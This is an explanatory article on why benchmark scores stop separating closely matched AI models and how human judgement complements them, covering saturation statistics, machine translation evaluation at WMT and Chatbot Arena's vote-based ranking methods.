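# Human judgement as a complement to benchmarks when AI models score alike

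## When benchmark scores stop separating models

Human evaluation of AI models means asking people, rather than a scoring program, how good a model's output is. Most published comparisons of language models instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, such as multiple-choice questions with an answer key or programming problems with tests. Benchmarks are cheap and fast, and anyone can repeat them under the same conditions. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose a product, and safety evaluators use them to estimate whether a new model can do something dangerous that its predecessors could not. All these uses depend on scores that differ by more than chance, but the scores of leading models are often too close to meet that condition.

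GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, illustrates the problem. Its makers kept only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts did. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the work of a company that tests models, lists the scores as of 1 September 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. That gap amounts to half a question. (Vals AI poses the questions in two formats, with and without worked examples, which is presumably where the half comes from.)

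If the 198 questions are a sample from a large supply of similar ones, another 198 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a model that answers a share s of n questions correctly, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), or about 1.5 percentage points for the leader here. The gap between two models contains the chance error of both scores, so its standard error is larger, about 2.1 points for the top two. By convention, statisticians treat a gap as real only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty if the models were equally good. This rough test cannot distinguish the leader from any of the next 23 models on the list, the last of which scored 90.91%.

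A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from the ranking of the top two dozen models, although their listed input prices differ fiftyfold. The cheapest may be just as good for the buyer's purpose, or much worse. A safety evaluator has a harder problem, because a test can show little of a new model's added ability when scores are already near the maximum. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models.

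### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. They use "stagnation" for scores that are alike but well below the ceiling. Researchers can learn little more about the best models from a saturated benchmark, but a stagnated one may separate them again once someone builds a better kind of model. In slides on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI version 1, a collection of abstract grid puzzles, where a breakthrough in model design ended the stagnation.

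Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how much a benchmark has lost its ability to separate models. It uses the number of questions n, the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅.

1. Shrink the test to an effective size m = n^α. The default exponent α is 0.5, so that m is the square root of n.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m].
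3. Divide the gap by that error to get the normalised spread: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Convert the spread into the index: S = exp(−R²).

Identical scores give an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues label values between 0.01 and 0.3 low, those between 0.7 and 0.9 high, and those of 0.9 and above very high. They shrink n in step 1 for convenience, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would give the largest tests tiny errors and an index near zero.

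The choice of exponent can change the index greatly. Suppose the top model scores 92% and the fifth-ranked model 90% on a test of 1,000 questions. With the default exponent, the 1,000 questions count as about 32, and the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points. R is then 0.28 and the index is 0.93 (very high). With an exponent of 1, all 1,000 questions count, and the standard error is 1.3 points. R is then 1.56 and the index is 0.09 (low).

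So the labels depend heavily on a convention. When Akhtar and colleagues raised the exponent from 0.5 to 1 on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 18.3% of them kept their label. A "low" label can also mislead, because the usual rule may still not separate the first model from the fifth. In the example, the gap is 1.56 standard errors even when every question counts, which is below the 1.96 that the rule requires. A gap of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to an index of about 0.02. On big tests, the default exponent has the opposite problem and understates how well the models are separated. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 expert-level questions and 11.4 points between first and fifth, gets a spread of only 1.23, where the plain n would give nearly 9.

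The index's formula also has no term for the benchmark's ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. A high index is evidence that the leading models' scores are close together, but readers need the scores themselves to tell whether the models are near the ceiling.

With those cautions, Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had a high or very high index, including 14 with a very high one. Most of the 60 came from developers' own reports between January 2022 and November 2025. The share with a high index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Age and test size were nonetheless the two most consistent predictors when the researchers modelled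 all the properties together. They suggest that developers gradually optimise against any fixed target, though their data cannot establish the cause. The link with size is less informative because the formula for the index includes the number of questions and automatically gives larger tests a lower index. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

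Saturation can be good news. If a test validly measures a task and every leading model gets close to the maximum score, the models may have mastered that task, and a buyer who needs nothing else can choose on price.

### What better tests can do

One way to separate models with close scores is to use a longer test. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Separating 95.45% from 95.20% by the 1.96 rule would take roughly 55,000 questions like those in GPQA Diamond, which is too many to write in practice.

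Better analysis can help without adding questions to the benchmark. Two models normally answer the same questions, so an analyst can subtract their results question by question, which largely cancels out the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, together with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller than the ordinary method. Many published rankings are not analysed this carefully. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such analysis, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. It also points out that when a model picks its words partly at random, its score can change between runs by more than the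 reported gap between two models. Published standard errors may also be too small by 40 to 60%, according to work by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Evaluators can also write harder tests, which has worked repeatedly, but for shorter and shorter periods. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems grouped into tiers. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest tier. Later that year its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Hard tests also tend to be small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index that combines nine demanding tests, including one with 66 tasks and another with 40. If a model passes half of 66 tasks, its score has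 a standard error of about 6 points. Artificial Analysis runs each of those tasks three times, which reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers but not the error from which tasks the makers happened to choose.

A test of easy questions can become more informative if it scores models on consistency. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam does this by measuring how often a model gets easy questions right every time. The best model reached 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). For a company that plans to run the same request a million times, a score like this may be a better guide than results on another set of hard problems.

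The most ambitious fix is to put many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each model has a single ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Scores then follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat when the model is too weak for the test, steep in the middle, and flat again when the model is too strong. The paper estimates these numbers for about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, without votes or new test runs. The method can compare two models even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification, and that the scale has most of the faults of the benchmarks it is built from.

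Pooling benchmarks adds information. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fitted a similar scale to the scores that developers had reported and checked how well it predicted the ranking of models on benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation rose from 0.804 with a selected suite of ten benchmarks to 0.839 with the full pool. But benchmarks on which the leading models have reached the flat upper part of the curve add very little to a comparison of those models, however many such benchmarks the pool holds. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 156.3. Their ranges, apparently confidence intervals, are 152.3 to 163.1 and 153.5 to 163.9, which overlap almost entirely.

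### What people may notice

These repairs mostly help benchmarks measure more precisely what they already score. People may see a difference between two models for at least three reasons unrelated to precision.

People apply criteria that the test omits. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's program checks only the letter of the chosen option, not the reasoning. A physicist who reads two correct answers might find one explanation clear and the other muddled, or notice that a model reached the right letter by a bad argument. Fifty thousand more questions would give a very precise share of correct letters but still would not measure the quality of the explanations. Test makers can add a missing criterion once they think of it. For example, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page includes a test of how models communicate, with 30 judged personality traits. But readers can object to problems that the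 test makers did not anticipate.

People can also judge a piece of work as a whole. An automatic check of a long report usually looks for separate points, and a report can include them all and still contradict itself, bury the main finding or answer a slightly different question from the one the client asked. For some kinds of work, there is no sensible list of points to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. More tasks with checkable answers would not have shown this.

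The remaining reason is that a public test may not include the tasks a user needs done. An insurer, for example, may need letters to claimants, in a certain tone, from badly organised files. Two models with the same average on a public test can differ a good deal on that work, and the insurer's own staff will try them on exactly that work. Adding more questions of the same sort to the public test makes its average more precise, but the insurer needs to know how the models perform on its letters. In principle the insurer could turn its files into a private benchmark, but it would also have to write down what makes a letter good.

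Human judgement is often less statistically precise than a test. If judges compare 100 pairs of outputs, the standard error of a model's win rate (the share of comparisons it wins, ignoring ties) is about 5 percentage points. A win rate of 55% is then too close to 50% to show a real preference, and nearly 400 comparisons would be needed to show one. Human judgement is useful when the models differ substantially in something that people care about. *DSArena* (2026) collected 2,038 votes on data-science reports by AI agents. The first-placed model, Claude Opus 5, led the second by 133 rating points (95% interval 72.5 to 195.6), which corresponds to winning about two of every three decisive comparisons between them.

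People and benchmarks usually agree when models differ widely in ability. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 2,104 paid annotators with the scores on 160 benchmarks of four Llama 2 chat models from Meta, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The annotators read more than 13,000 single questions and longer conversations, and said how strongly they preferred the Llama answer or the answer of GPT-3.5. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these preferences, but preferences on language assistance were unrelated to most benchmarks. On safety and on prompts meant to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse with the annotators.

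This is good evidence that a cheap test can tell a weak model from a strong one, but it has little bearing on whether the test can separate models of similar ability. Schaeffer and colleagues had only four data points from one model family, and almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate across them. Other studies with more models find a similar overall pattern. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), the benchmark scores of seven audio models correlated at 0.851 with user satisfaction, and the paper suggests that the remaining variation may come from users and benchmarks giving weight to different qualities.

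*HandWorldBench* (2026) compares automatic scores with human judgements for eleven models that generate video centred on hands. The automatic scores ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.964. On individual pairs of videos, however, they matched the human choice less often when the two scores were close. Agreement was 88.9% when the score gap was above the median and 73.7% when it was at or below it.

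A benchmark tuned to match preferences in one range of ability may not match them in another. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) tuned benchmarks in this way using small models, and the resulting benchmarks ranked larger models no better than chance.

### Ways of asking people

Evaluators collect human judgements in several forms, and the form affects the answer.

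- Absolute ratings: the judge grades one output at a time, for instance from 1 to 7. This is simple, but one judge's 5 may be another's 6.
- Rubrics: the evaluator draws up a list of criteria in advance, and the output earns or loses points on each. The grade is easier to explain, at the risk of omitting something important in the same way as a benchmark.
- Pairwise comparison: the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. A statistical method, usually the Bradley–Terry model, then turns many such choices into one score per model.
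- Marking errors: the judge goes through the output and marks each mistake, often with its type and severity.
- Hands-on testing: experienced people use a model freely, on whatever they like, and report their impressions. Practitioners often call this a vibe check.

Some evaluators also use another AI model as the judge. This saves money, but may fail when models are closely matched, which is when a judge is most needed. *4DCodeBench* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild moving scenes as code, found that its model judge's individual verdicts agreed with human ones at close to the chance rate when two models were within 50 rating points of each other. Agreement reached 90% only when the gap was 343 points.

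In any form of human evaluation, a judge who knows that an output comes from a favourite company, or from a machine rather than a colleague, may grade it by its source instead of its quality. Organisers of blind comparisons withhold this information, and careful ones also randomise which output appears on the left. Blinding is easy for a pair of short texts but much harder in hands-on testing, where people usually know which model they are using. Even in a blind comparison, a regular user may recognise a model by its usual phrasing or layout.

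The organisers also need to know whether the judges are responding to the outputs or guessing. The simplest check is to give two judges the same items and count how often they reach the same verdict, which is their raw agreement. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of outputs from models A and B, with no ties. Both choose A in 68 pairs and both choose B in 8. They disagree on the other 24, with each judge choosing A in 12 of them, so each chooses A 80 times in total. Their raw agreement is 76%. But two people who chose A at random 80% of the time, without reading the outputs, would agree on average on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pairs.

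Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each judge had chosen A half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 76% would have given a kappa of 0.52. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges chose each option. *4DCodeBench* reports a high kappa of 0.816 between its human judges, but some of the models it covered were very unequal. When outputs are closely matched, judges have fewer clear differences to agree on and may declare many ties. In *HandWorldBench*'s evaluation of the smoothness of motion over time, 1,259 of 2,792 human responses were ties, and the published agreement rates exclude ties.

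Low agreement can mean that the judges were careless, that the outputs were equally good, or that the judges wanted different things, as a lawyer and a client might from the same letter. High agreement can also mislead, because judges who all prefer longer answers will agree whether or not those answers are better.

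## Machine translation: professional translators and the limits of automatic metrics

Translation researchers had to compare closely matched systems years before chatbot makers did. A passage can have many good translations, so there is no single correct answer to check against, and paying people to read every system's output is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore wrote programs, called automatic metrics, that estimate translation quality, but they also kept using human judges. Since 2006 the event now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a regular competition judged by people, and since 2007 its organisers have checked how well the metrics agree with the human judgements.

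### What BLEU compares

BLEU dates from 2002 and was the standard metric for many years. It compares a system's output with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. It calculates the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. A penalty for short outputs stops a system from scoring well by translating only the easy parts.

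Suppose the reference is "The minister rejected the proposal on Monday". The output "The minister accepted the proposal on Monday" matches it in 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 two-word sequences, 2 of 5 three-word sequences and 1 of 4 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^¼ = 0.49, although the meaning is reversed. "On Monday the minister turned down the plan" is a good translation, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its score is zero.

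Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where many such accidents cancel out. A poor system gets words wrong throughout the set and will usually score lower than a good one. But if two systems both translate nearly everything correctly, the gap between their scores may mostly reflect which one happens to choose the same words as the reference translator.

Researchers designed later metrics to fix this. One, chrF, matches sequences of characters, which gives some credit for the right word with the wrong ending. Others use neural networks to compare meanings, and some need no reference translation.

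### When only the top systems are compared

The leading metrics at WMT 2019 had correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9 across all the systems in a language pair. Ma and colleagues, who reported those results, then removed the weaker systems step by step. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they did so, and it was near zero or negative when only the best four systems were left.

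Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether metrics fail on good translations, as this seemed to suggest. They computed the correlation between metric scores and human ratings for every group of four or eight neighbouring systems in the ranking. The results for these small groups were very unstable, with no consistent trend from weak systems to strong ones. For German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the systems in such a group may be too close for even the human ratings to separate, so any agreement with the metric would be luck. If so, the metrics' apparent failure on the best systems is mainly due to how close those systems are, rather than how good they are.

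They also showed that a few very bad systems can make a metric look reliable. For English–German, BLEU's correlation with human judgements was 0.97 across all 22 systems, but 0.81 without the two worst outliers. Removing the same two systems reduced the correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that uses no reference translation, from 0.92 to −0.01. Almost all of its apparent agreement with people came from two systems that anyone could have rejected. The comparison of four Llama 2 models by Schaeffer and colleagues has the same weakness.

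### The 2018 parity dispute

Human judges can miss differences too. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese–English news. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), the Microsoft team had asked bilingual crowd workers to rate translations against the Chinese source without seeing the surrounding sentences. The team based its claim on finding no significant difference between the ratings of the system's output and those of a professional's translation.

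When judges find no difference between two translations, the translations may be equally good, or the judges may have been unable to see the difference. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the second possibility in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They showed professional translators a human and a machine translation side by side and asked which was better, or whether the two were tied. Some comparisons covered single sentences and others whole documents. The translators judged adequacy (whether the translation conveys the meaning of the source) separately from fluency (whether it reads well in English).

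| Question | Text shown | Human preferred | Machine preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy | Whole documents | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 50% | 22% | 29% |

With about 200 judgements in each row, the machine's lead on the adequacy of single sentences could easily be chance, but the human lead on whole documents was statistically significant. On fluency, the professionals significantly preferred the human translation even when they judged single sentences, so context was not the only reason they disagreed with the crowd. Still, the difference between the sentence and document results is good evidence that context mattered, because both come from the same experiment.

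Some translation errors are invisible in a single sentence. Chinese writers often leave out a pronoun that English requires. If a translator supplies "he", the sentence may read well, and only the previous sentence shows that the subject was a company. A system may also translate a product's name one way in the first sentence and another way in the third. Each version is acceptable alone, but a reader of the whole article will think there are two products. Systems of that time usually translated one sentence at a time, so they were prone to these errors.

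*A Set of Recommendations* raises a related objection to using crowd workers. The studies that had supported the practice were done when systems were much weaker and their mistakes were easier to spot, so the findings might not carry over to better systems.

The effect of context may be smaller today. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) ranked ten translation sources, one of them human, first from judgements of separate segments and then from judgements of whole documents. The two rankings were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.895). Judgements of whole documents separated the sources into six groups instead of four. But judgements of incoherent documents still produced five groups, so much of the gain may come from seeing more text at once and little from the text's coherence. This does not overturn the 2018 result, which compared people with one older system.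 Current systems can translate a whole document at once and probably make fewer errors that only context reveals.

### Rating a translation or marking its errors

WMT's organisers have used three main methods of collecting judgements over the past decade.

In **direct assessment**, a rater reads one translation and scores it from 0 to 100 with a slider. Some raters are more generous than others, so the organisers put each person's scores on a common scale before averaging them by system. In 2019 they typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. The method is quick, but a rater who gives a translation 70 doesn't record what was wrong with it.

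**Multidimensional Quality Metrics** (MQM) is a human evaluation method in which professional translators mark every error and record its type and severity. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) gives the weights used at WMT: 25 points for a passage that is not a translation at all, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor error of punctuation. The score is the sum of these points, and lower is better.

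The French sentence "Le ministre n'a pas exclu une hausse des impôts avant l'été" means that the minister has not ruled out a tax increase before the summer. A system might translate this as "The minister has ruled out a increase in taxes before the summer", with no full stop.

- "Has ruled out" reverses the meaning: major accuracy error, 5 points.
- "A increase" should be "an increase": minor grammar error, 1 point.
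- The full stop is missing: minor punctuation error, 0.1 points.

The total is 6.1. A clumsy but correct version, "The minister did not exclude a rise of the taxes before the summer.", might get 2 points for two awkward phrases, a much better score. But the weights are a convention. Five awkward phrases add as many points as one reversed meaning, and a strict judge who called an awkward phrase a major error would add 5 points for it instead of 1.

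*Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a compromise called **error span annotation** (ESA). Judges highlight the errors and label each one major or minor, but do not sort them by type. They then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. This takes less work than MQM, and judges have to look for errors before they choose a score.

The choice of judges and method can change the ranking. Freitag and colleagues, in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), had professional translators apply MQM to the top systems of WMT 2020 in two language pairs, with the full documents in view. The resulting order differed substantially from the one that WMT had obtained from crowd workers, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output. Some neural metrics even matched the professionals' judgements better than the crowd did. Expertise may not account for all of this,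 since the professionals also had to point to specific errors where the crowd gave an overall impression. Either way, ratings from people were not automatically better than a metric. (Expert and lay readers of fiction also disagree, as a later section describes.)

### The 2025 competition

WMT has since moved towards the critics' recommendations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services that the organisers added. Professional annotators judged translations of whole documents in about 15 language pairs, using MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and ESA for most others. All the source texts were originals, because using translated texts as sources can distort the results. For several kinds of text, the organisers also selected the hardest documents using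 a model that predicts difficulty.

Under these stricter conditions, machines did better against people than in 2018. WMT groups systems into clusters whose members its statistical tests cannot separate. The human translations were in the winning cluster in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and led the other models in 14 pairs. The main objections to Microsoft's study, that it relied on crowd workers and isolated sentences, do not apply here. However, the human translations are the work of particular translators on a particular commission, and better ones might have ranked higher.

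Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, yet Kocmi and colleagues found that people rated it considerably below the best systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organisers issued before the human results, had warned that automatic scores were biased towards systems that use re-ranking. Such a system generates several candidate translations and submits the one that scores best on a metric. If the organisers use a similar metric, the system does well partly because it has picked outputs that the metric overrates. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) likewise reported that the leader on automatic scores did not always come first when people rated the translations.

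Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) report an extreme failure of automatic metrics in *In the Blind*. While preparing references for the 2026 competition, they generated up to 26 candidate translations of each of 3,277 documents and used metrics that need no reference to choose among them. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, nine of them wrongly. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, an error that someone who reads the requested language would spot at a glance.

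The same researchers checked three of these metrics against the human judgements from 2025. For the translations that people had rated best, the correlation between metric and human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET-XL and 0.07 for CometKiwi-XL. These figures are low partly because people scored the translations at 94 out of 100 on average, which leaves little variation for a metric to match, as Mathur and colleagues explained. But the metrics were also weak on a broader set of almost 26,000 translations. When Kanojia and colleagues compared two translations of the same passage, even MetricX-24 scored the one that people preferred higher only 58% of the time.

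### How finely people can separate systems

Human judges do not always separate the leaders either. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight systems from WMT 2024, counting the human reference as one. On its sample, the official ESA scores put seven of the eight in a single cluster. Using the full official data added only one cluster, which separated the human reference from the others. When the researchers collected new ESA judgements for the same sample, they got six clusters, and their own more detailed procedure gave seven.

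The number of clusters rose from two to six without a change of method, so the care organisers take in running an evaluation can matter as much as the procedure they choose. More clusters do not prove that the new order is correct. In this study, the machines also scored higher than the human reference on accuracy.

The ties arise partly because judges disagree a great deal about single translations. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this disagreement by showing judges several translations of the same document side by side. An error in one can alert the judge to the same error in another, and the judge has to read the source only once. Professional translators judged nine systems and a human translation on English–Japanese texts from WMT 2025. Showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds,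 and the average disagreement between two judges of the same translation from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale.

Seventeen points is still large compared with the gaps between the top systems. When judges saw three translations at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2, a competition entry called Algharb 82.6 and the human translator 81.3. The test had 97 passages, each judged twice. If the judges' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between two systems is roughly 1.5 points, so a gap of less than about 3 points could be chance. The top three are therefore tied, while Claude 4, at 78.9, is probably behind Gemini. The human translator came fifth when judges saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four, but that change may also be chance.

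Zouhar and colleagues found that in side-by-side judging, a translation gets a slightly lower score when a stronger one is next to it. The effect was very small, but an organiser has to vary which systems appear together, or some will be shown alongside stronger systems than others are.

### The 2026 competition

WMT adopted the contrastive form of ESA for its 2026 competition. It also planned to stop publishing preliminary automatic rankings and using automatic scores to decide which systems people would judge (WMT, 2026). Only obviously broken systems, or the weakest if there were too many entries, could be left out of the human evaluation.

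The competition now relies less on human translations. Many language pairs had no human reference, and WMT describes the references that did exist as machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. A metric that compares an output with such a reference partly measures how closely the output resembles another machine's translation. The references built by Kanojia and colleagues also competed as a separate entry. Human judges rated them level with the strongest systems where the software had chosen a leading model's translation, and up to 17 points lower where it had not.

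Even simple metrics can put a wide field of systems in roughly the right order. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which introduces a family of translation models, quotes the official 2026 results for chrF, a metric that matches characters. Its agreement with human rankings of whole systems was 0.890, where 1 is perfect, though that figure covers every pair of systems, including many that are far apart in quality. Its correlation with human judgements of individual passages was only 0.601.

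*Hy-MT3* also describes a model judge that grades translations against a rubric. On 651 translations between Chinese and English, its repeated scores varied far less than the scores of ten human annotators. Repeatability helps in detecting small differences, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a metric can consistently give high marks to fluent Russian when the translation should be in Kazakh.

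## Chatbot Arena: ranking close models by millions of votes

Chatbot Arena lets anyone judge answers to any question, and relies on the number of votes to average out individual mistakes. Translation researchers instead ask a few professionals to judge texts that the organisers have chosen. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company, which changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026.

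A visitor types a prompt of their own, such as a request for a firm but polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor reads both letters and picks the better one or declares a tie. They do not have to give a reason or follow a rubric.

The prompts come from people who wanted an answer, and new prompts arrive all the time, so there is no fixed answer key for a model to memorise. But a single vote carries very little information, so the ranking depends on how many votes Arena has and how it combines them.

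### From votes to scores

Arena could simply publish each model's win rate, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for the strength of the opposition. It gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the higher-scored model wins.

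A program then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable by maximising the log-likelihood, the sum of ln P(winner beats loser) over all the votes. If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 votes, the sum is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that A beats B. This is largest at p = 0.6, so the gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With hundreds of models, no set of scores will reproduce every pair's win rate exactly, so the program finds the scores that best fit all the votes together.

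Arena reports scores on the Elo scale used in chess. A win rate p means a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, so 55% is 35 points, 60% is 70 points, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion as 400 times θ, which with natural logarithms would turn 55% into 80 points, but base 10 fits the width of the intervals that Arena publishes.

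The basic formula doesn't account for ties. Huang and colleagues explain that Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. Suppose A wins 45 votes, B wins 30 and 25 are ties. A then has 57.5% of the counted wins and a lead of 52 points. If Arena dropped the ties, A would have 45 of 75 votes, or 60%, and a lead of 70 points.

On Arena's text leaderboard in late 2026, roughly a quarter of the votes on the top models were ties. Arena also offers a version that excludes ties, in which the leader's score rises from 1,526 to 1,550, its lead over third place grows from 15 points to 17, and the first eight models keep their order. The ranking method and its settings can matter more. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of four methods, which found that both can change the results on the same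 votes.

### The assumption that quality lies on one line

The Bradley–Terry model places all chatbots on a single scale. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so under this model A must beat C 69% of the time, though real votes may not follow this pattern.

Suppose a third of users care most about brevity and rank three models A, B, C. Another third care most about accuracy and rank them B, C, A, and the rest care most about friendliness and rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although one model in each pair wins two thirds of the votes. This case is extreme, but any single score hides some disagreement of this kind.

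Arena (2026) publishes separate rankings for dozens of categories, which helps when preferences depend on the type of prompt but not when users disagree about the same prompt. Each category also has fewer votes, and one with a tenth of the votes has error margins about three times as wide.

A score also depends on the mix of prompts, which can change while the model stays the same. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes from some single-model chats have counted since May. Arena turns 10% of these chats into comparisons of two models. Their prompts are longer and harder than usual, and more of them involve coding.

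Arena noticed two biases in the new votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It corrected for both by adding terms to the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θᵢ − θⱼ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂.

x₁ records the position of the answers, and x₂ records whether one of the models comes from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. The program estimates b₁ and b₂ together with the scores, so a general preference for the left-hand answer no longer raises the scores of models that happened to appear on the left. The method can remove only biases that have been measured. Style control, covered in the next section, applies the same idea to length and formatting.

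### Which gaps are real

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.1 with a standard error of 3.3, so its interval runs from 1,117.6 to 1,130.5. The interval accounts for chance error from the limited number of votes, but not for a bias that all voters share.

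Arena's *Ranking Method* explains how the company turns intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. These are some of the entries from late 2026:

| Place | Company | Score | Votes | Possible ranks | Predicted win rate of the leader against it |
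|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| 20 | Moonshot | 1,487 ± 4 | 41,402 | 11–32 | 55.6% |
| 23 | OpenAI | 1,485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13–34 | 55.9% |
| 100 | DeepSeek | 1,439 ± 4 | 51,180 | 87–117 | 62.3% |

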